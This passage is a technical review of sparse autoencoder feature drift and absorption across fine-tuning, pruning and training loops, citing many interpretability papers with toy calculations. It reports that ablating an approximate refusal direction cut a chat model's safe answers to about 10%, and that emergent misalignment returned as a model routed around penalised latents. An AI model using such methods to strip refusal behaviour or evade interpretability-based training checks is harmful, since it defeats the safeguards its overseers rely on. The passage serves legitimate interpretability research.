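The same approach can follow a model through many checkpoints. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) fits an SAE at successive checkpoints of a training run, starting each from the previous one. The activations change gradually, so each SAE needs little extra training, and comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints should be less noisy. But the SAE is still retrained at every checkpoint, and retraining alone can change its latents.

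The null step measures how much retraining alone makes an SAE's features drift. It retrains the base model's SAE with the same recipe on activations from the base model, which stays frozen, so any drift must come from the retraining. The method appears in *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the files released with the paper *Retraining Is the Confound* (2026). In late August 2026, the release still described the paper as anonymous for double-blind review, so the paper's findings are provisional.

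The researchers fine-tuned a small public model on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, in five ways. One used supervised examples and four used reinforcement learning, including one with shuffled labels. They fitted 112 SAEs to the checkpoints at four layers, starting each SAE in a series from the previous one. They also ran seven-step null series on the frozen model.

For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, retraining alone reproduced 95.1% of the apparent drift, or 91.3% after adjusting for frozen latents. The adjustment matters because dead latents don't move, so a series with more of them seems to drift less.

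Suppose the average similarity between old and new decoder columns fell to 0.900 during fine-tuning and to 0.905 in the null series. The drifts would be 0.100 and 0.095, so the null series would account for 95% of the drift seen during fine-tuning. Someone who saw only the fine-tuning result might attribute the full 0.100 to fine-tuning, when the null series leaves only 0.005 unexplained.

The remaining 9% could still include a substantial change, because for small angles, one minus the cosine similarity grows with the square of the distance moved. If the movement caused by the model is at right angles to the movement caused by retraining, 9% of the squared distance corresponds to about 30% of the distance. Averaging several refits could make the movement caused by the model easier to see, because the random movements from retraining would partly cancel, leaving any consistent movement from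 the model.

The share comes from one layer of one small model. The researchers repeated the SAE training with different seeds but not the fine-tuning, so they can't tell whether another fine-tuning run would have moved the latents differently. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) addresses that gap by comparing a supervised model with the spread among six reinforcement-learning runs of Qwen3-1.7B. These runs also differ in length, and one has a different recipe, so the spread is wider than seed noise alone. A difference that exceeds the spread is therefore less likely to be noise, but a real change is easier to miss.

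The null series would also make a good test of whether absorption compounds. In these series, an SAE is retrained seven times on an unchanged model, each time starting from the previous weights, and the release includes the weights from every step. Measuring absorption in each SAE would show whether these warm starts introduce new cases of it. First letters may not be the right concept to test, because a model this small may not represent spelling reliably.

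### Keeping the old autoencoder

Keeping the SAE fixed avoids drift from retraining, but this is only useful if the SAE still works on the fine-tuned model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024) that it often does. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, SAEs trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as SAEs trained on the chat model itself. The base-model SAEs didn't transfer on Gemma v1 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually far from the base model's.

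The old SAEs also failed on tokens with exceptionally large activations, which make up less than 1% of tokens and occur mostly at the start of a text. Kissane and colleagues fixed this on Mistral-7B by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens. The updated SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with a notably lower L0. They didn't check whether its latents were equally interpretable. The lower L0 makes this worth checking, because sparser SAEs tend to show more feature absorption.

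*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested how well SAEs trained on base models transfer to chat models, using six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving a base SAE from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving it from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The total loss was about 9% compared with SAEs trained on the chat models. Those chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data, so the gap might have been larger if they had been trained on more.

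Kissane and colleagues took successful SAE transfer as a sign that the base and chat models' activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. On about 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, yet the base SAE still captured much of how the chat activations differed. They propose that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones, a process they call feature drift.

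They support this by counting how many active latents the two models share on those tokens. The number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each model has 100 active latents per token, so the two shared only about 18 to 67 of them. The features present may still be the same even though different latents fire, because absorption can move a feature from one latent to another.

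The case study on refusal provides stronger evidence. Earlier research had found a direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues approximated this direction using the 64 base-SAE latents that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in the chat model. Removing the approximate direction from the model's activations lowered the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%. Adding it to the activations on harmless prompts made the model refuse about half the time. A direction built from the 64 latents that best distinguished the prompts in the base model had much weaker effects, and the two sets shared only 5 latents.

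These interventions show that directions already in the old SAE can control behaviour that appeared with fine-tuning. The approximation built from 64 latents had a similarity of only 0.51 to the true refusal direction, so it leaves out much of that direction.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a single SAE for all checkpoints. They train it on activations pooled from the base model and all its later versions, then freeze it. They argue that sequential refits are poorly suited to finding new features because each dictionary inherits from the last. Across 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about ten latents accounted for most of the change at layer 27. Latents for arithmetic operators and answer layout became more active, while latents for the people, objects and units in a problem became less active.

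Adding the decoder directions of the amplified latents to the base model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, counting only correct answers in the required format. The fully trained model scored 17.5%. This supports the finding about amplified latents, since adding a direction doesn't depend on when the latent fires. It doesn't explain why the other latents became less active.

Good reconstruction can also hide problems with individual latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studies models trained on their own output. Refitting the old SAE removed most of the reconstruction gap, but on Pythia, classifiers built on the refitted SAE's top few latents stayed worse, while those built on all its latents did not. Either absorption or splitting would have this effect.

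### Absorption scores on pruned models

Pruning makes a language model smaller by setting many of its weights to zero. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, kept existing SAEs fixed and measured first-letter absorption before and after removing half of each model's weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. WANDA also factors in how strong each weight's input usually is, and SparseGPT is designed to preserve each layer's output.

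The table shows their full absorption score, which covers cases where a letter's main latents are silent and another latent supplies its direction.

| | Unpruned | Magnitude | WANDA | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 0–8 | 3.5% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 9–17 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 18–25 | 13.7% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all layers | 6.5% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
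| Mistral-7B, three layers | 41.5% | 43.7% | 38.1% | 37.2% |

Most changes in the absorption score are small, and they go in both directions. The SAE's weights didn't change, so training can't have created new absorption. The score can change only because the model's activations changed or because SAEBench fitted new probes to them. If pruning damages the model's knowledge of difficult words, the probes misclassify those words, which removes them from the test.

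A lower absorption score doesn't necessarily mean the autoencoder is better. In the last eight layers of Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning lowered full absorption from 13.7% to 11.8% while the reconstruction error doubled. Other tests were also much more sensitive to pruning than the absorption test. In layers 9 to 17, magnitude pruning lowered the score for removing spurious correlations from 0.305 to 0.130.

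The paper explains the damage through the perturbation energy $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared change that pruning makes to a layer's output. If $E_0$ is the SAE's average squared error before pruning, its error afterwards is at most

$$\left(\sqrt{E_0} + (1+L)\,\varepsilon\right)^2,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the SAE's output can change with its input. This explains why methods that preserve a layer's output do less harm. It says little about absorption, because it covers only total reconstruction error. It also doesn't strictly apply to the Gemma Scope SAEs in the main experiments. Their JumpReLU latents jump from zero to a positive value at a threshold, so no finite $L$ exists, and this threshold is where a weakened parent latent would go silent.

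An earlier paper compares reused SAEs with a retrained one. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with WANDA and tested four SAEs on the result. They reused the original SAE, made two copies of it with some of its own weights pruned, and trained a new one. These are the results for the residual stream at layer 12:

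| | Reused | Reused, 25% pruned | Reused, 50% pruned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption fraction | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Full absorption | 10.2% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| L0 | 82 | 89 | 87 | 4,659 |

The retrained SAE had more than three times as much absorption by one measure and almost none by the other. Neither result is informative, because the SAE had thousands of active latents per token (last row). It was hardly sparse, so its scores can't be compared with those of SAEs that had fewer than 100.

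When so many latents are active, at least one of a letter's main latents will almost always fire, which keeps full absorption near zero. The absorption fraction can still rise, because SAEBench counts small overlaps, which add up over thousands of latents. If the main latents supply 9 of the 10 units in the model's activation and 2,300 others add 0.002 units each, the others contribute 4.6 units in total. The absorption fraction is then 4.6 out of 13.6 (9 + 4.6), or 34%, even though the main latents are working well.

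The 2025 paper also treats higher absorption scores as better, while the 2026 paper treats them as worse. The 2025 paper's conclusion that a reused SAE performs about as well as a retrained one may hold for reconstruction, but its absorption results neither support nor refute that conclusion. The 2026 paper leaves retraining after pruning to future work, so a fair comparison at equal L0 is still missing.

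### How absorption can imitate a change in the model

Suppose fine-tuning the four-feature toy model raises the child feature's share of inputs from 5% to 15% without changing the parent. The child always occurs with the parent, and we keep using an old SAE with full absorption.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that contain the parent | 25% | 25% |
| Inputs that contain the child | 5% | 15% |
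| Inputs on which the parent latent fires | 20% | 10% |
| Recall of the parent latent | 80% | 40% |

The model represents mammals exactly as often as before, but its inputs include more pigs, so the parent latent now fires half as often. A researcher who tracked the latent's firing rate might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had suppressed the concept of mammals.

If the text is the same before and after fine-tuning, pigs are mentioned equally often, but the fine-tuned model may represent "pig" more strongly on those words. The absorbed latent's encoder row is $f_0 - f_1$, so its input is the parent's strength minus the child's. If the parent stays at 1 and the child rises from 0.2 to 1, the latent falls from 0.8 to 0.

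*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies fixed SAEs to Gemma 3 1B as the model learns four tasks. It argues that any change in a latent reflects a real shift in the model's representations, because the SAE can't adapt. On identical text, a change in a latent does mean that the model's activation has changed, but the concept the latent is labeled with may not have. In the example, the mammal latent stopped firing even though only the concept "pig" had changed.

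Du and colleagues' weakened latents are ambiguous in the same way. They may have weakened because reinforcement learning made the model represent the contents of a problem less strongly, or because more specific latents took over some cases. Such handovers could also contribute to the low overlap between active latents that Galichin and colleagues found, as could ordinary competition in a TopK SAE, where a small change in the activation can push one latent out of the top 100 and let another in.

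Refitting can also create gaps in where a general latent fires. If "pig" was too rare to have its own latent before fine-tuning, the refitted SAE may learn one and then absorb "mammal" into it. Shi, Han and colleagues report in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* that supervised fine-tuning quickly introduces many highly specialised features. If a refitted SAE gives these features their own latents, those latents could absorb more general ones, and supervised fine-tuning might then seem to erase general concepts that the model still has.

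Measuring decoder drift wouldn't reveal this. In the toy model, the parent's column doesn't move, and the child's rotates from $f_1$ to $f_0 + f_1$, which has a similarity of 0.71 to its old direction. That is just above the 0.7 cut-off in the sleeper-agent experiments, so neither latent would be counted as changed, even after full absorption. Comparing decoder columns can therefore miss the gap completely. The gap does affect firing rates, but there it can be mistaken for a change in the model.

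Absorption can also hide a real change. Suppose fine-tuning removes the "mammal" direction from the model's activations on "pig" but leaves the "pig" direction in place. The old pig latent still fires and adds both directions to the reconstruction. Anyone who checked the reconstruction for "mammal" would still find it, even though the model no longer represents it on "pig".

### Telling the two apart

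The simplest check is a linear probe for the parent concept, trained on labelled examples before fine-tuning and then kept fixed. The probe uses the model's activations directly, so a gap in the SAE can't affect it. If the mammal latent stops firing on "pig" but the probe still detects a mammal there, the model has probably kept the concept.

The old probe can fail without the concept having disappeared, because fine-tuning may have moved its direction. A second probe, trained on the new model, helps to separate these cases when a latent has gone quiet:

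| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | the model kept the concept, and the SAE misses it |
| fails | works | the concept's direction moved |
| fails | fails | the model no longer represents the concept in a form a linear probe can read |

A new probe can also classify pigs as mammals even if the model has dropped "mammal". If its training examples include pigs, it may learn to count anything with the "pig" direction as a mammal. Training the probe without pigs and then testing it on pigs makes this less likely.

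When both probes work, the SAE is at fault, but absorption may not be the cause. The next step is to split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual, the part it fails to reconstruct, and look for the parent's direction in each. If another latent supplies the direction, the cause is absorption. If the direction is mostly in the residual, the SAE doesn't represent it on those inputs.

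The residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, is especially worth checking after fine-tuning. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* trained detectors to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. On Pythia models, the detectors did worse with the SAE's reconstruction than with the original activations, but the residual contained much of the missing evidence. A reused SAE can therefore miss part of what fine-tuning changed, even if its latents look stable.

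These tests show whether a gap exists, but not what caused it. Finding the cause in a refitted SAE requires measuring recall as well as the usual drift in the null step. It also requires a second control that changes the text but not the model, like stage D in stage-wise diffing, because more mentions of pigs in the training text could cause absorption on their own.

Suppose the parent latent's recall is 80% before fine-tuning and 50% in the SAE refitted to the new model. If recall is 78% after the null step, in which the SAE is retrained with the model and text unchanged, retraining alone accounts for only 2 of the 30 lost points. If recall is 55% after refitting to the base model on the new text, the change of text accounts for another 23. The remaining 5 points are lost only when the model changes too. Like any comparison between cycles, this one requires the same labelled examples, equal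 L0 and several seeds.

Even the last 5 points could be due to absorption. The new model may represent "pig" more strongly, in which case a pig latent would improve the SAE's training objective more. The null step only identifies the part of the drop that retraining would have caused anyway, so the probe is still needed to check whether the model has kept the concept.

Another option is to train an SAE only on what fine-tuning changed. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a "diff-SAE", trained on the chat model's activation minus the base model's activation for the same token. If "mammal" is equally strong in both models, it cancels out, so no child latent can absorb it. This removes the most misleading case, in which a concept that never changed seems to disappear. Features that did change can still absorb one another, and the diff-SAE can't show whether the original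 mammal latent fails to fire on some tokens where it should.

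## Loops in which the features change the model or its data

In the cases so far, a gap in a latent affected only what researchers could learn about a model. If they use the latent to choose training data or to compute a training signal, the gap can affect the model itself. The example below is a calculation with the toy model, not an experimental finding.

### A latent that selects data

At the toy model's rates, "mammal" is present on 250 of every 1,000 tokens, and "pig" is also present on 50 of those. If the SAE has fully absorbed the parent, its mammal latent fires on only the other 200. A team that collects text about mammals by keeping the tokens on which this latent fires loses all 50 pig tokens.

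If the next SAE trains only on the selected data, its mammal latent can fire on all 200 remaining mammal tokens, for a recall of 100%. That recall is meaningless because the selection has already removed every token the old latent missed.

The new SAE's behavior on the full text would depend on its starting weights. Plain gradient descent changes an encoder row only along directions that occur in the training data, and the pig direction no longer occurs there. After a restart, nothing in training makes the mammal latent subtract "pig", so it would probably fire on pigs. With a warm start, the latent keeps its old row $f_0 - f_1$ and still fails to fire on them.

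If the next SAE instead trains on all 1,000 tokens, the pigs are back and absorption can re-form.

| Next SAE | Recall on the selected data | Recall on the full text |
|---|---|---|
| New start, selected data | 200 of 200 | probably 250 of 250 |
| Warm start, selected data | 200 of 200 | 200 of 250 |
| New start, full data | 200 of 200 | about 200 of 250 |

Recall on the selected data is perfect in all three cases, so a team needs a fixed set of labelled tokens from the original text to tell the cases apart. The first SAE is the best detector, but a language model trained on the same selected data would learn nothing about pigs from it.

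The loss compounds if each selection starts from the previous one. Suppose the next SAE learns a latent for whales, which account for 40 of the remaining 200 mammal tokens, and this latent also absorbs the mammal feature on those tokens. A second selection then leaves 160 of the original 250 mammal tokens. If the team selects from the full text each time, it loses only the tokens that the current SAE misses.

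Selecting whole documents would do less damage, because a document about pigs may also mention other mammals. If every document had three mammal words, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being "pig", only 0.8% of documents would mention pigs and no other mammal. Real documents are less mixed. For example, a guide to pig farming may use "pig" a hundred times and name no other mammal.

### A latent that supplies a training signal

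Now suppose the team wants the model to represent mammals less strongly, and adds the mammal latent's activation to the model's loss as a penalty. The latent is off on the 50 pig tokens and passes back no gradient there, so the penalty acts on only 200 of the 250 mammal tokens. Training could bring the penalty to zero while the model still represented "mammal" at full strength on "pig". Changes learned on horses might still carry over to pigs, since the model uses the same weights for both.

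The absorbed encoder row also distorts the signal on the other 200 tokens. On "horse", the activation is $f_0$ and the latent's input is 1. The smallest change that brings this input to zero is

$$f_0 \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac{1}{2}f_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}f_1,$$

which moves the activation by 0.71, compared with 1 for removing $f_0$ altogether. Half of the mammal direction is still there, and the model now represents the horse as partly a pig.

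Both problems come from the encoder row. A method that removes the parent latent's decoder column from the activations would avoid them in the toy model, because that column is still exactly $f_0$ and the removal doesn't depend on whether the latent fires.

### Models trained on their own output

A model can also change its own training data without an SAE selecting anything. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* follows Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B through five generations of training on model-written text. In each generation, the current model writes about 5 million tokens, and training on them produces the next model. A control model trains for the same number of steps on fresh text from The Pile, which separates the effect of synthetic text from that of further training.

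The models became worse at predicting real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times its own control's for Gemma.

The researchers examined every generation with SAEs trained on the original model. They tested BatchTopK SAEs of three widths, a JumpReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on Pythia, and JumpReLU SAEs at three layers of Gemma. They used each SAE both frozen and fine-tuned to the current generation. Fine-tuning always started from the original SAE, not the one fitted to the previous generation, so the model went through five cycles but each SAE went through only one. Faults could therefore build up in the model but not in the SAE's weights.

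On Pythia, the frozen SAEs reconstructed each generation less well than the last, relative to the control. On Gemma, the decline was small at layer 5 and large at layer 19. Fine-tuning the SAE mostly repaired the reconstruction in both models. On Pythia, classifiers built on a few latents remained damaged, especially those that used just one. Gemma had no consistent damage of this kind.

The paper offers a simple explanation for the Pythia result, based on an autoencoder without the sparsity rule. In such an autoencoder, as in the GPT-2 restarts, different sets of latents can cover the same space and reconstruct it equally well. Suppose one latent is $+1$ when a concept is present and $-1$ when it's absent, and a second latent is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new latents that each identify the concept correctly only 75% of the time, although a classifier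 that uses both is still always right.

The researchers mention absorption in their review of earlier work but didn't measure it. The SAEBench tests they ran cover reconstruction, sparsity, classification from a few latents, and concept removal. The Pythia result could come from absorption, splitting, or a rotation like the one above. The SAE's latents also didn't influence what the model learned next, so this isn't a loop in which one cycle's features shape the next. The researchers trained each line of models only once, and their error bars cover only repeated fine-tuning of the SAE.

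Training on a model's own output could make absorption seem to shrink. Earlier work cited in the paper found that such training tends to remove rare content. Suppose a mammal latent doesn't fire on pigs because of absorption. If pigs fell from 5% of the toy inputs to 1% while other mammals stayed at 20%, the latent's recall would rise from 80% to 95% with no change to the SAE. Testing every generation on the same real text prevents this.

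### Fitting the model to a fixed SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the model to fit the SAE, whereas researchers usually refit the SAE when the two don't match. They inserted a frozen SAE after one layer, so the later layers received its reconstruction instead of the original activation. This makes the model's predictions worse, so they trained the model to bring its predictions back towards those of the original model without the SAE.

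Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the model's original weights frozen and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. It builds each correction from two thin matrices, which have far fewer numbers to train than the full matrix. With Gemma Scope SAEs, training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the gap in prediction loss. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

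In those experiments, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. The SAE's input stayed the same, so its SAEBench absorption score could not have changed. They adapted every layer in a separate experiment with their own TopK SAE, which had an L0 of 64, and tested that one on SAEBench:

| | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |
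| Classification from one latent | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Spurious correlation removal, average | 0.289 | 0.314 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, average | 0.111 | 0.145 |

The difference in absorption is too small to count as an increase. The other three scores improved even though absorption did not fall, so a model can work better with an SAE whose general latents still have the same gaps.

The toy model suggests why. If the mammal direction has strength $a$ and the pig direction has strength $b$, a fully absorbed SAE turns the activation $af_0 + bf_1$ into

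$$\max(a,b)\,f_0 + b\,f_1.$$

This is exact whenever "mammal" is at least as strong as "pig". When both have strength 1, the mammal latent is off, but the reconstruction is perfect and the predictions don't change, so training doesn't push the mammal latent to fire.

Suppose instead that the mammal direction has strength 0.9 on some pig tokens. The SAE reconstructs it at 1, which is slightly too strong. The model can remove this error by raising the strength to 1, and the mammal latent still stays off. The model's activations would then more closely match the fixed mixture of "mammal" and "pig" in the pig latent.

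That might make absorption worse in the next cycle. In the toy experiments, absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied, and adapting the model could remove some of that variation. A new SAE trained on the adapted model might then absorb the parent completely. Chen and colleagues didn't train a new SAE on the adapted model, so this is speculation. They cite two earlier projects that trained a model and its SAEs together from scratch, and describe both as limited to toy settings.

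### Holding a model to its earlier features

An SAE can also help a model keep what it has learned. Fine-tuning a model on one task after another often makes it worse at the earlier ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAE-FD*, try to prevent this by penalising changes in the model's SAE features. They train a Gated SAE with an L1 penalty on the base model and keep it frozen. After each task, they save the model's activations on 200 examples. While the model learns later tasks, they pass the saved and current activations through the SAE and penalise the difference between the resulting features.

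The penalty has two terms. The magnitude term covers only the set $\mathcal{A}$ of latents that were active on the saved example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{A}}\bigl(f_k^{\text{now}} - f_k^{\text{saved}}\bigr)^2.$$

The other term is one minus the cosine similarity between the two full lists of latent values. Both terms use pre-ReLU values, which can be negative. Training adjusts the penalty's weight so that the penalty makes up about 15% of the total loss.

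The main test used eight tasks in sequence, including completing Python code and simplifying German news. With SAE-FD, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 52.7% at the end and had lost an average of 0.46 points on the earlier tasks. With plain fine-tuning, it averaged 34.3% and lost 18.5 points. With GORP, the best competing method in that comparison, it averaged 50.4% and lost 0.70 points, but GORP's published result came from a shorter training schedule.

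It's less clear how much of this benefit comes from the SAE, because penalising changes in the raw activations also worked fairly well. Mistral-7B lost 3.33 points with that method and 1.47 with SAE-FD, while Vicuna-7B lost 0.96 and 0.69 respectively. But the raw-activation version used only squared differences, while SAE-FD also used a cosine term, which may account for part of its advantage. On Llama, removing that term from SAE-FD raised the loss from 0.46 to 0.84 points. A fairer control would apply both terms to the raw activations.

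Zhang, Li and colleagues checked the frozen SAE's reconstructions on Vicuna but didn't measure absorption. The variance explained fell from 94.65% before the first task to 90.29% after the eighth. Here too, good reconstruction doesn't show whether the general latents fire in every case where they should.

An absorbed latent would weaken the magnitude term. Suppose a saved example contains "pig", and training on a later task removes the mammal direction from the model's activation there but leaves the pig direction unchanged. The table shows the two terms for a simplified SAE with two latents and no gate.

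| | Clean SAE | Absorbed SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Saved values (mammal, pig) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Values after the change | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Latents in the magnitude term | mammal, pig | pig |
| Magnitude loss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cosine loss | 0.29 | 0.29 |

With the absorbed SAE, the mammal latent was off when the researchers saved the example, so the magnitude term leaves it out. The pig latent's value doesn't change, because its encoder row responds only to "pig". The cosine term still changes when "mammal" is lost, but in the full SAE, with 32,768 latents, a change in one value would usually affect it much less. The SAE is frozen, so its gaps can't grow, but they leave the same concepts poorly protected through every later task.

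### Pushing the model away from a feature

Using SAE features to stop a model from learning something may fail even if the features are accurate. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues this in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, using the example of a model that trains on maths problems solved in pirate-speak and learns both the maths and the pirate-speak. According to Goodfire, removing the pirate directions from the gradient at each training step doesn't prevent the model from learning pirate-speak, because it learns to express the concept another way.

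This is Goodfire's position, and the essay gives no experiment to support it. Goodfire also develops alternative methods, so it has an interest in the simple one failing. Its claim applies only when the data imply that the model needs to learn the concept. Goodfire says that some ways of training with interpretability tools have held up in its own experiments.

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the best independent evidence for the claim. The researchers study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after such training and looked for latents that could both cause and reduce the wider misbehaviour. They chose 20 latents from a Goodfire SAE at layer 20.

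They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on these latents. For a latent that misalignment makes stronger, the penalty on each token is

$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(z^{\text{now}} - z^{\text{base}}\bigr)^2,$$

where $z^{\text{now}}$ and $z^{\text{base}}$ are the latent's activations in the current and original models. The penalty is zero unless the latent has become stronger than it was in the original model. For latents that misalignment weakens, the penalty works in the opposite direction.

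The method worked well for one pass through the training data. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of the test questions. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalising randomly chosen latents worked much less well or not at all. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, the misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties.

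The experiments give good evidence about where the misalignment returned. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 didn't prevent its return, so those layers didn't need to learn a way around the penalty. Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment. A new search at layer 20 found more latents that affected the behaviour, and penalising these along with the first 20 kept misalignment lower. Most likely, the model came to use directions at or before layer 20 that the first 20 latents didn't cover.

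This supports Goodfire's broader point, though the method penalises latent activations rather than removing directions from the gradient. The model's change of route is also different from absorption, which is a fault in the SAE, but absorption could make such a change easier. In the toy model, an absorbed mammal latent is off whenever "mammal" and "pig" have equal strength, so the model could double both on a pig token and the penalty on the mammal latent would stay at zero.

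The first 20 latents may have missed some cases because other latents had absorbed them, or the model may have learned to use quite different directions. To find out, one could check whether the newly found latents fire where the first 20 don't and whether their decoder columns contain the same directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu don't report this test.

Other evidence counts against reading Goodfire's claim as a general rule. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) removed unwanted concept directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning, which reduced misaligned responses tenfold without harming performance on the training task. An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, used SAE latents as the concepts to remove. This completely eliminated a misleading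 link between gender and the correct answer, but on a second task, in which the model had to answer one of two questions and ignore the other, the method worked in only 10 of 16 cases.

The condition in Goodfire's claim may explain some of the difference. In the gender task, the model could fit the training data without using gender, so training put less pressure on it to recover the blocked concept. A summary post on the method describes the model as learning to rely on other concepts, which is a success only if those concepts don't reproduce the unwanted behaviour. But the misalignment in BLOCK-EM returned even though the model could give bad financial advice without misbehaving elsewhere. A tenfold reduction at the end of fine-tuning also doesn't rule out a similar return after longer training.

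### From an absorbed latent to worse features

Absorption can make features worse from one cycle to the next only if a gap in one SAE changes the model or its data, and that change opens further gaps in the next SAE. The experiments measure parts of this process, but none covers the whole loop.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A general latent misses cases that a specific latent covers | Measured by Chanin and colleagues in existing SAEs |
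| Selecting data with the general latent removes those cases | Argued from the 1,000-token example |
| A model trained on the selected data represents those cases less well | Argued |
| Fitting a model to an absorbing SAE changes absorption | Measured once by Chen and colleagues, with almost no difference |
| Training a model on its own output leaves single latents less informative | Measured on Pythia, but the cause is unknown and no latent guided the training |
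| A model pushed away from chosen latents uses other directions | Supported by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, but not linked to absorption |
| A new SAE trained on the changed model has more absorption | Argued |

Whether the loss compounds depends on the last link. To test it, researchers would have to select data with an SAE's latents, train the model on that data, fit a new SAE, and measure absorption in every cycle. They would need the null-step control and also a second loop that removed the same amount of data at random. If recall fell only in the loop that used the latents to select data, the gaps in those latents would be a likely cause.
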